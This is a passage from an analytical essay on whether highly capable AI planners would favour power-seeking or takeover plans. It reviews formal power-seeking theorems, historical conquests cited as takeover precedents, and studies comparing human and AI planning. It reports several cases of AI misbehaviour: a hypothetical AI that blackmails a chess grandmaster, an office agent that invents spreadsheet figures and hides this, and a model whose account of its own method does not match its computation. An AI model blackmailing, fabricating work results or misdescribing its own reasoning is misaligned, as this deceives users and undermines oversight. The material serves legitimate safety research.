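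The same commenter suspected that the danger comes from assuming that the AI will maximise its chance of success. It might instead go through possible plans and take the first that seems good enough. Suppose an honest plan has a 60% chance of working, and a plan that also involves seizing other people's laboratories has a 75% chance. A planner that maximises will seize the laboratories, while one that needs only a 50% chance will take whichever plan it thinks of first, so its choice depends on its prior over plans. If the requirement rises to 70%, the honest plan no longer qualifies and both planners choose the seizure. Settling for an adequate plan is therefore most reassuring for tasks that safe methods can achieve fairly reliably.

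In another online discussion, someone imagined asking an AI for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster at chess. The AI considers that its user might have a heart attack, or get arrogant and ignore its advice, so it tells the user to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that the AI knows about his affair, and he loses on purpose. Ordinary good moves would very probably have won the game too, but the blackmail removes a few remaining ways to fail.

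Another participant in that discussion noted that chess is hard for people, yet programmers long ago built programs that search for good moves and do nothing of this kind. So a goal that people find difficult doesn't necessarily require a dangerous plan. Bensinger's premise is more plausible for goals that need a lot of money, equipment or cooperation, such as emulating a human brain, because other people control those things. Curing cancer may or may not be such a goal, since a cure might turn out to be surprisingly simple.

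### Counting goals instead of plans

The most developed mathematical work on this subject is about goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, start with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. The game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and eats either a cherry or an apple. If an agent values these endings at 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible orders. Death ranks first in two of them and a fruit in the other four, so an agent that always chooses its favourite ending will stay alive in four of the six. They count staying alive as a way of seeking power, because dying leaves Pac-Man with no options.

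Earlier work by Turner and colleagues showed something similar for agents that choose perfectly. The newer theorem also covers many imperfect agents, if they are retargetable. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as dying and surviving, and let θ stand for an agent's adjustable settings, such as the values it gives to each ending. The agent is retargetable from A to B if some way of rearranging the settings turns every θ that favours A into one that favours B. Suppose n different rearrangements do this, they always lead to different settings, and all of those settings are allowed. Then, among all the rearranged versions of any θ, those that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to one. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2, because we can swap the value of death with the value of either fruit.

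The theorem applies only if the agent's behaviour responds to its settings in the right way. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a stubborn agent that always runs into the ghost, whatever values we give it, so rearranging those values never makes it avoid the ghost. They also list cases in which their results should not worry us, including when an AI's aims match human interests and when developers can retarget an AI only between individual actions. An AI that developers can retarget between final outcomes is more useful, but also more worrying.

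They speculate that better learning methods will be more retargetable, because a method that can train an agent for many tasks can also train it for tasks that require power. Their example is the game Montezuma's Revenge, where an early deep-learning method called DQN could not find its way out of the first room, so no reward could have taught it to value anything outside that room. A later method, Go-Explore, explored much better and could pursue many more goals. In terms of the formula, greater capability made new kinds of plan possible.

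The "most" in this theorem counts all rearrangements equally. Developers don't choose settings at random, so they could still train for a goal that only one rearrangement in a thousand produces. Thorstad makes a similar objection. An agent that values being shut down more than anything else will shut itself down. We can rearrange its values so that it would rather explore the next room, but the agent acts on the values it has. To predict its behaviour from the rearrangements, we need some reason to think it could easily have ended up with one of them.

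He also shows how much depends on what we count. Suppose an agent can enter one of two small rooms or be permanently off. The earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues implies that most rearrangements of the agent's values favour a room, since each room contains more possible futures than the off state. Thorstad replaces the off state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. By the same reasoning, most rearrangements now favour Dreamland. Accepting this result would give us an easy solution to the problem of agents that resist shutdown. One could object that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then the argument no longer relies on counting possible futures.

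Dreamland also raises a problem for counting plans. Two plans to buy a microscope that differ only in the wording of the order form are different as texts but the same for any practical purpose. Bensinger's draw avoids some of this by favouring short plans, but which plans are short depends partly on the language we write them in. He says that any existing formal language will do, which is plausible only if the dangerous plans outweigh the safe ones by a wide margin in every such language.

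### What random desires would do

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He calls the agent Sia and draws her desires at random, so that she is no more likely to favor one outcome than another. In any single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. For example, she might choose between calculating more digits of π and taking a break to reuse the atoms in our bodies. Having more atoms might help her calculate later, but she might prefer not to stop.

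Even odds are not very comforting when one of two options would kill everyone, but they count against the idea that simply being rational makes nearly every agent likely to choose the lethal one. Gallow argues that we can't conclude that Sia will pursue resources just because they would be useful to her. We also have to consider what she would give up to get them. He would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk.

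Gallow finds three biases. Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, acts that preserve her present desires. She also tends to favour acts that give her more choices later. For example, suppose she is offered a different prize on each of five days and can take only one. She will take the first day's prize only if she prefers it to the other four. The chance of that is one in five, so she will wait 80% of the time.

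A bias towards having more choices need not be a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. All else equal, random desires may make her more likely to pull the trigger, because doing so can lead to further choices. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

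These results weaken general predictions about AI with unknown goals more than they weaken Bensinger's claim, which specifies the goal. A planner that badly wants a brain emulation could use a lot of money, whatever agents with random desires would prefer. Gallow's warning about drawbacks still applies, because the planner also has to consider whether seizing the money would provoke resistance or take longer than raising it. He also doubts that a system trained for a task would have random desires, though he assumes it for the sake of argument.

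Even the desire-preservation result is open to dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent isn't irrational for abandoning a goal, because once the goal is gone, the agent isn't failing to pursue anything it still wants. That seems right after the goal is gone, but before then the agent still has the reason to resist losing it that Yudkowsky and Soares illustrated with the murder pill.

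In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticisms. He thinks power is a convergent goal in a real but limited sense. He represents a situation by the set of gambles over final outcomes that the agent could still choose. If one option leaves open every gamble that another does, and more, the agent loses nothing by taking it, whatever its goals. Often, though, each option leaves open something that the other rules out. For example, a year at sea and a year in parliament give you different kinds of power, and we can't say which you will prefer without knowing what you want.

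Tarsney concludes that convergence often won't help us predict what an agent will do, but is more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would not have to give up one kind of power for another. This partly supports Bensinger, whose argument is about planners far more capable than any person, and explains why ordinary people's ambitions are a poor test of the theory. But Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and he isn't sure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe.

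### Character or weakness

The odds that a successful human plan is dangerous have been low so far, but we can't tell from this record whether people seldom propose dangerous plans or whether such plans seldom work for them. The odds depend on the prior odds that a proposed plan is dangerous and on the ratio of the success rate of dangerous plans to that of safe ones. Odds of one in a million could come from prior odds of 1:10,000 and a ratio of 0.01, or from prior odds of 1:100 and a ratio of 0.0001. If people suddenly became much more powerful and the ratio rose to 10 in both cases, the odds would be 1:1,000 in the first case and 1:10 in the second.

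Some historical cases are rough tests of this, because small groups have occasionally had a large advantage over everyone around them. Kokotajlo has cited the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro as precedents for an AI takeover. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532, Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. Neither had shown much reluctance to use violence, and their better weapons helped plans succeed that would have been absurd at home. Before they sailed, an observer in Spain might have thought they were harmless because of their character, when mostly they had lacked the opportunity to do harm.

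The Spanish conquerors are not a fair sample of humanity, because people who volunteer for a conquest are unusually willing to conquer, and most Spaniards stayed at home. The conquerors also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox devastated the people they were fighting. So the conquests show that some human planners with better equipment will use it to seize power, but not that all of them will. They also show that a small group can succeed if it exploits divisions among its opponents.

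Thorstad thinks our character explains much of our harmlessness. He says he would have uses for more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. He accepts that most of us sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, but far fewer pursue great power at serious cost to others, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because we would fail, but also because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

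This is some evidence about intelligent planners in general. If intelligence by itself produced a strong desire for power, we should see more of that desire in people. Thorstad also notes that an AI's values can be wrong without being dangerous. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would not disempower humanity unless it also cared far too little about us. A prior close to even odds therefore needs more support than the observation that AI values will probably differ from ours.

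Still, most people have never had a realistic opportunity to take over the world, so their lack of interest in doing so is largely untested. The average rate of dangerous plans also doesn't show how those plans are distributed among people. If everyone proposes a dangerous plan once in 10,000 attempts, the prior is almost the same as if one person in 10,000 proposes only dangerous plans. In the second case, the other 9,999 people can try to stop that person. But if a developer runs thousands of copies of one AI, the copies may share the same weaknesses, and we can't rely on them to restrain each other in the same way.

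AI systems, too, may behave well because of their character or because they are weak. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that it was not yet dangerous to train an RL agent to complete a task, because such agents could not learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. If they were right, those agents behaved well because they were weak, and their record is almost no evidence about their priors.

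## How AI plans compare with human plans on the same tasks

Bensinger did not measure whether an AI system's plans are closer to human plans or to random ones. Since then, several groups of researchers have given people and AI systems the same tasks and compared how they did them. The tasks are much smaller than emulating a brain, and include copying figures from bills, playing a board game and finding the odd one out among four buttons. The results are mostly evidence about method, although some AI systems cheated on the office tasks.

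### Office work

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* They chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records and making a company's web page, and hired three freelance professionals to do each one. Four AI agents, programs that use a language model to operate a computer, also attempted every task. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o (2024) and the other on Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). This produced 48 human and 64 agent records of actions and screens.

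The raw records are hard to compare. The average human record had 981 actions and the average agent record had 34, partly because typing a short phrase and entering a whole file each count as one action. The researchers' software therefore split each record wherever the screen changed a lot. A language model then merged the pieces that belonged together and labeled each resulting step, such as applying formatting to a data sheet. Steps can contain smaller steps, down to single clicks. To compare two workers, the language model matched their steps, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

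At the top level, people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, and 99.8% of the matched steps came in the same order. Two people working without AI shared 84.0%. By this measure, agents differed from people about as much as people differed from each other, which is roughly what Cannell and Pope would expect.

The similarity mostly disappears in the smaller steps within each large one. Agents wrote programs for 93.8% of the work, even when designing a logo or making slides, while many of the freelancers used Excel, PowerPoint and other software with buttons and menus. When Wang and colleagues compared the smaller steps, agents matched people 34.9% of the time if the people programmed, but only 7.1% of the time if they didn't.

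Suppose a person and an agent both have to find the average of a column of numbers. If we describe only the result, any two successful plans match, because both produce the average. The plans also match if we describe both as "analyse the data". With a little more detail they differ, because the person opens a spreadsheet and picks a function from a menu, while the agent writes three lines of code. If we list every keystroke, even two people using the same spreadsheet will hardly ever match. A percentage of similarity therefore means very little unless we know how detailed the description is and how well two people match at the same level of detail.

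The 84.0% provides that comparison for the top level. To interpret the 7.1%, we would need to know how well a person who programs matches one who doesn't, and those two might match just as poorly. If so, the agents' plans resemble those of a programmer who doesn't use a mouse, and are not especially alien.

Some of the similarity between human and AI plans at the top level comes from the task instructions. The instructions for one task were to clean, analyse and chart some data and then make slides about it, so anyone who followed them would take those steps in that order. There are no such instructions for fast whole-brain emulation, so the similarity might not extend to it.

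### Invented figures

In one task, workers had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. The freelancers found this trivial. One agent couldn't read the images, so it filled the spreadsheet with plausible numbers it had made up and delivered that. It didn't mention this even in its reasoning trace. In another task, an agent that had trouble reading the company reports its user had supplied searched the web for reports instead. Overall, the agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than people's.

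According to its record, the agent that made up the numbers had still performed the step "extract the data from the bills". Wang and colleagues observe that a step's label often repeated the user's instruction when the agent was doing something else, because agents rarely said when they departed from it. So some of the 83.0% may match in name only. The same problem arises with a plan for brain emulation, where the step "obtain 20 electron microscopes" could mean buying them or stealing them. We can compare the safety of plans only if we describe them in enough detail to tell honest steps from dishonest ones.

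The agent could do the job honestly. When the researchers gave it a description of how a person had done the task, it looked at the bills one at a time and got the figures right, but it hadn't found this plan on its own. People invent figures too, but these freelancers had little reason to, because they had an easy way to do the work properly and client ratings to protect.

The freelancers also did things nobody had asked for. Two of the three who built a web page made sure it worked on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all the agents' pages were for laptops only. Like the foreman who thought about people walking under the window, these two freelancers filled in a requirement that the instructions left out. However, three freelancers and one web page are too few to support a general conclusion.

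### Looking ahead in a board game

Two planners can take the same action after very different deliberation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the deliberation itself in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using the game four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Psychologists had already studied how people plan in this game. Language models have probably seen much less of it than of chess, so they can rely less on memory.

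Twenty-seven models played a tournament, with four games between each pair. The developers of 13 of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, release only summaries of their models' reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the 9,696 readable traces from the other 14, which include DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B and mostly date from 2025. GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree that showed which moves the player had considered, which replies it expected to each, and so on. A person did the same by hand for 140 traces, and the two sets of trees were very similar.

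The models' deepest lookahead averaged 1.78 moves, counting each player's moves separately. The figure for people is between 4 and 6, and rises with skill. But earlier researchers inferred the human figure by fitting a computer model to people's moves, whereas Chen and colleagues took the AI figure from what the models wrote. A person who wrote down their thoughts might mention fewer than four moves, and an AI might look ahead without writing anything down. The difference is large, but nobody has measured people and AI models in the same way.

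The models also seemed to ignore much of the looking ahead that they did write down. To test this, Chen and colleagues tried to predict each model's moves from its tree. They gave every position a score based on patterns such as three in a row, and then valued each possible move as

V = (1 − γ) × (score right after the move) + γ × (value after the opponent's best reply).

If the tree goes further, the same formula gives the value after the reply, except that the player then picks the best continuation for itself. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the player cares about what happens later. Suppose one move scores 5 now but −3 after the opponent's best reply, while a second scores 2 now and 1 after the reply. The first is worth 5 − 8γ and the second is worth 2 − γ, so the player prefers the first move if γ is below about 0.43 and the second if γ is higher.

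The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model tested. Assuming a short-sighted player (γ = 0) gave the right prediction in 1,236 cases where assuming one that used the whole tree (γ = 1) gave the wrong one, and the reverse was true in 512 cases. Earlier work found that people's moves, by contrast, are easier to predict if we assume they use the deeper positions. Models that considered more first moves won more games, but when the researchers controlled for this, looking further ahead made no measurable difference.

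Chen and colleagues also cut paragraphs from the traces of three models, gave each model its shortened trace and asked it to move again. When they cut the paragraphs about the move a model had originally chosen, the three models changed their moves 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of the time. Cutting the longest discussion of a rejected move changed almost nothing. When they put back only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences, the models changed their moves less than 5% of the time. Putting back the deeper analysis as well lowered that rate by at most another 2.1 percentage points. This test may understate how much the deeper analysis mattered, because a verdict in the remaining paragraphs, such as that a move is strong, may have come from looking further ahead.

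Chen and colleagues point out that people new to a game also tend to think ahead quickly and not very far. The models' written reasoning resembled that of experts, but their choices were more like those of beginners. The researchers suggest that a model's predictions several moves ahead may be so unreliable that it does better to ignore them, or that networks may be bad at using the value of a distant position to evaluate the current one. They also suggest that people stop thinking about things that don't affect their decisions because thinking is tiring, and that models don't have this reason to stop.

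These results come from one game and from models that developers have since replaced. If they hold more widely, they are reassuring for now, because seizing resources often pays off only after many further steps, and a planner that ignores distant consequences has less reason to do it. But the researchers propose training models to act on deeper lookahead. This would make their planning more like a human expert's, but it could also make them more dangerous by removing one of the weaknesses that may currently keep dangerous plans from working.

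### A model's own text

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) offers another explanation for short-sightedness. Language models learn from human text, but their own writing differs from it systematically. A prompt from a person is therefore slightly unfamiliar to a model, so the model is uncertain how to continue and defaults to what is typical for that kind of task. As it writes, its own text makes up more of the context, and its plan becomes more stable.

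The researchers tested two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and no people. Each model wrote 69 lists of 60 guesses at the height of a random British adult. The researchers checked how well the model's internal activity predicted the guess about three places further on. The predictions improved as the lists got longer, until they explained nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. However, both models always chose the most probable next word or number, which can lead a model into a repetitive pattern, and a repetitive list gets easier to predict whether or not the model planned it.

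In a second experiment, the models had to continue a list of 64 random numbers. When the true average was 50, Llama's first number averaged 43.7 after a random list and 49.2 after a list it had written itself. This fits the theory, but Llama came significantly closer to the true average with its own lists for only three of the seven averages tested. It moved further away for two others, and Qwen showed no significant change for any. Yan and colleagues have a plausible idea about how human writing could remain slightly unfamiliar to a model that learned from it, but the evidence is thin.

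### Gathering evidence and using it

Many plans, including most scientific ones, involve finding things out and then acting on them. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that separates these two steps. A player has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. On each turn, up to three buttons may be unavailable. After between 2 and 15 presses, the player identifies the 90% button.

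At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the odd one. If the player presses button A and sees red, Bayes' rule raises the chance for A to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 37.5%.

A second red raises it to about 52%, whereas a green on the first press would have lowered it to about 6%. The best strategy for this game is to keep pressing whichever available button is currently most likely to be the odd one, and then name the most likely of the four. A player who did this perfectly would win 67.8% of the time.

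Forty-six people played 100 games each and won about 61%, and the best language models did about as well. The researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have won from the same presses each player saw. The gap between that rate and 67.8% is what the player lost by pressing the wrong buttons, and the rest of the shortfall comes from drawing the wrong conclusion. People lost 1.5 percentage points through their presses and 5.8 through their conclusions, while models that wrote long reasoning traces lost 5.1 and 2.9, respectively.

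People and models therefore reached similar results in different ways. The people were better at choosing what to look at, and the models were better at working out what it meant. Comparing only how often they won would not have shown this difference.

The researchers tested eight models with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from bad conclusions by 10.9 points, but their losses from bad presses by only 3.0. The researchers also fitted a model of behaviour to every player, with settings such as how quickly the player forgot early evidence and how firmly it acted on its beliefs. Extended reasoning usually moved the AI systems closer to people on these settings. Guiomar and colleagues describe this as a shift towards human-like strategies, but people are also fairly close to the perfect player in this game, so a system that was simply getting better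 would move towards people whether or not it reasoned as they do. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to test systems on a task where people reliably make a particular mistake, and see whether better systems start to make it too.

They also tested Centaur, a family of language models that other researchers had trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. These models played little better than chance, and their settings were far from the human ones. So training a model to copy human choices did not give it the human strategy, at least in this game.

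### Thinking aloud

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared what people say while working on a problem with the reasoning traces that models produce. They drew on psychology research to list 28 elements of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, working backwards from a goal and judging how much one knows. They then used GPT-4.1 to mark where each element appeared in 192,212 model traces and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud.

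Most of those model traces come from problems that the people never saw. The direct comparison uses 450 traces from 15 models on 30 problems that need no expert knowledge. The models were open ones such as Qwen3, Olmo 3 and smaller networks trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Nearly all were from 2025, and none were among the strongest of that year.

Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces. After adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in models. Only two were more common in people: self-awareness, which here means assessing one's own knowledge and abilities, and awareness of the situation, including other people in it. Part of the difference may come from comparing speech with writing, because people who think aloud leave out steps they have practised many times. That would make most elements look rarer in people, so the two exceptions are more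 striking.

People and models differed most clearly when their answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 2, people's reasoning scored 1.81 for logical coherence when they got the answer right and 1.02 when they got it wrong. People also showed slightly more self-awareness when they were wrong. The models' reasoning stayed highly coherent even when their answers were wrong. Many of us review colleagues' plans by noticing when the reasoning becomes muddled, but this works less well on a model.

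Li and colleagues also found that models most often started building a solution before they had worked out what the problem was. When people or models reasoned successfully, they usually began by identifying the important features and constraints. Telling models to follow the order of elements found in successful traces raised the accuracy of the strongest models by 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems, but made weaker models worse. The stronger models could evidently reason this way but didn't do so unprompted, like the office agent with the bills.

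The elements are fairly general, which limits what we can conclude from finding the same ones in people and models. A burglar, for example, also breaks problems into parts and works backwards from a goal. As with the office tasks, people and models look very similar in a broad description, but less similar once we compare when and how they use each element.

### How a model describes its own method

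Reasoning traces and explanations are useful for these comparisons only if they reflect how the model reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported a simple case in which an explanation did not match the model's computation. They traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together, these led to 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method that schools teach, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

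This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations but had to find its own way to add. Similarly, a model could give a scientist's reasons for buying microscopes but have decided to buy them in some other way.

The method isn't very alien, since plenty of people estimate a sum and then check the last digit. People also give wrong accounts of how they reached a decision. But if somebody tells us they carried the 1, we have other reasons to believe them, because we know how schools teach addition and have carried the 1 ourselves. A model's explanation may be our only reason to think it used the familiar method.

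An explanation after the fact is weaker evidence than a reasoning trace, because a trace can affect the answer that follows it. In the four-in-a-row experiment, removing certain paragraphs from the trace often changed the move. But much of the rest made no difference, and someone who only read the trace couldn't have known which parts mattered.

A model can also plan without the plan appearing in its text. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes. When it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

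Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave nearly the same couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from 2024. They counted the model as planning only if it represented a later word in advance, and if suppressing that representation both removed the word and changed the words leading up to it. Gemma wrote a good second line ending in "habit", but they found no sign that it had planned the rhyme. It seems to have chosen the word only when it reached the end of the line. On short programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even from one word to the next.

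A reader who saw only the two couplets could not tell which model had planned. The results also make it harder to generalize about how "AI" plans, because two language models trained in broadly similar ways used different methods for the same small task. One model can also use different methods on similar tasks. There are therefore many versions of the distribution A introduced earlier, and measuring how far one is from H may not help us much in judging the others.

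Researchers also can't measure every system they might want to. Chen and colleagues had to leave almost half of their models out of the analysis, including the best-known commercial systems of the time. Nainani and colleagues could examine Gemma because its developer, Google, publishes the network itself. Outside researchers therefore know most about how the weaker and more open systems plan, and can see least of the reasoning of the systems most likely to attempt something as hard as brain emulation.

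## Does training for success move plans away from human ones?

Comparisons between people and today's AI systems show how alike they are now, but not whether further training will make them less alike. If Cannell and Pope are right, an AI system's distribution over plans, A, is close to the human distribution, H, after pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which rewards results, is what would most likely move A away from H. Some of the clearest evidence comes from board games, where researchers could train one program on human play and another without it.

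### Go with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points and try to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind first trained it to predict human experts' moves, then had it play against itself and rewarded it for winning. Silver (2016) described this later stage as pursuing the correct goal of winning games "rather than maximizing predictive accuracy".

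Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games or any other reference to how people play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a training loop that starts from random play and the rules. In each position, a neural network gives every move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then explores the more promising continuations and usually selects a better move than the network first suggested. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner, which makes the next search stronger.

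Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict people's moves, using amateur games. On professional games, this network picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the network trained by self-play. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the program trained on human games within a day, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. The researchers suggest that it may have been learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

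The difference looks smaller in the accuracy figures than in the match results. Professionals often disagree about the best move, so even a network trained only to predict human moves was wrong nearly half the time. A network that had never seen a human game came within about five points of its accuracy. A larger version, trained for 40 days, was a stronger player and also matched professionals' moves slightly more often, at 51.3%. This is probably because many professional moves are good ones that any strong player will find. However, these figures are for the network's first suggestion. AlphaGo Zero chose its actual moves after a search, and those may have matched human moves less often.

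AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the opening corner sequences that professionals use. After 47 hours of training, its favourite was one that is common in professional play, but it later switched to a new variation. People learn early on about ladders, a way of capturing stones, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them much later than it learned other things. Someone who knew professional Go could have predicted much of what it would learn, but not the order or which sequence it would end up preferring.

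People can sometimes learn to understand unfamiliar play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that applied the same approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters using example positions. All four got better at solving similar positions. This is encouraging for people who review AI plans, but the grandmasters were among the best players in the world, and they learned only concepts that the researchers had managed to extract.

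### When people are part of the task

A network like AlphaZero's can also learn to play like a person if its developers train it to. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) presents Maia, a chess program that matches people's moves at different skill levels and can also predict their mistakes. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes Maia as a customised AlphaZero that learned from human games and predicted human moves better than existing chess engines did. Much of the difference between AlphaZero's moves and human ones therefore comes from what its developers rewarded, not from its being a neural network.

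Chess and Go are played without partners. In Diplomacy, seven players compete to control a map of Europe. Only one can win outright, but players can hardly win without supporting one another's armies. In the no-press version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. Human players have conventions for doing this. A program that learns by playing copies of itself may settle on different conventions, which work well among the copies but badly with anyone else.

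Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tested this in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one AI agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. One agent, DORA, had learned entirely by self-play, and an earlier study had found it superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the tournament, it averaged 13% of the points, slightly less than an equal share among seven players, and ranked 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games.

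Their own agent, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but training penalised it for straying too far from a model of human play. Two versions averaged 27% and 26% and ranked first and third. Three human experts judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus beats the best human players.

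They also trained an agent that learned from human games first and then practised by self-play with no penalty. This is the closest parallel to a language model, which is pretrained before RL. The agent moved away from human play as training went on, so a human starting point was not enough to keep it human-like, at least when it practised with copies of itself.

Another agent learned to beat six imitations of human players. Its training didn't penalise strange play, yet it came sixth in the tournament, with an average score of 23%. Practising among human-like players seems to have taught it much of what it needed to compete, because strange moves would have lost it their support.

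These results suggest that training for success preserves human ways of acting to the extent that they help the system succeed. A planner that has to persuade funders and hire technicians benefits from being easy to work with, but it benefits less once it no longer needs those people. Human-like play in Diplomacy also isn't always harmless, since good players sometimes betray their allies.

### Can RL find solutions the base model could not?

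Language models are first trained on human text, so researchers have asked whether RL teaches them new solutions or only makes them more likely to give ones they could already produce. They mostly study RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem. They test this by asking the base model, which has not had this RL training, for many answers to the same problem and checking whether any are right.

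If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and RL raises its success rate to 50% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. With one attempt at each problem, which is the usual measure, the average success rate rises from 1% to 25%. With 256 attempts at each, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from about 92% to 50%, because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

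In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

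A model with hundreds of attempts may get some answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes on one set of maths problems, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems. They also found that the base model would have been likely to write the trained model's answers, though they tested this on only two problems.

Imitation had a different effect. A model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that had itself gone through heavy RL, solved more problems than its own base model at every number of attempts. This training is a form of the distillation that Cannell describes. So a model can learn new methods from text, but if the text comes from another AI, imitating it need not make the model any more like people.

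### The dispute in 2026

Other researchers think the base model is not a hard limit. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), which reviews the argument, cites work by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged RL kept the trained model ahead of its base model. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that Yue's test can hide new abilities, because a model may learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number of others.

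Their explanation starts from the way developers usually run RL, in which the model makes perhaps eight attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds, the model's success rate on that problem is probably near one in eight, so it would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. Further training can make the model more reliable on that problem, but the problem was already one it could solve. Most of the training goes into problems like this, which makes the model less likely to find rarer solutions. In their own run, training for 20 passes through the data instead of five raised single-attempt success on two harder tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

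Chen, Zheng and colleagues then looked at problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After ordinary RL, the model could solve some of them, but it could no longer solve a larger number of other problems. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, the model solved more problems than the base model on the harder tests, even when both had 256 attempts at each problem.

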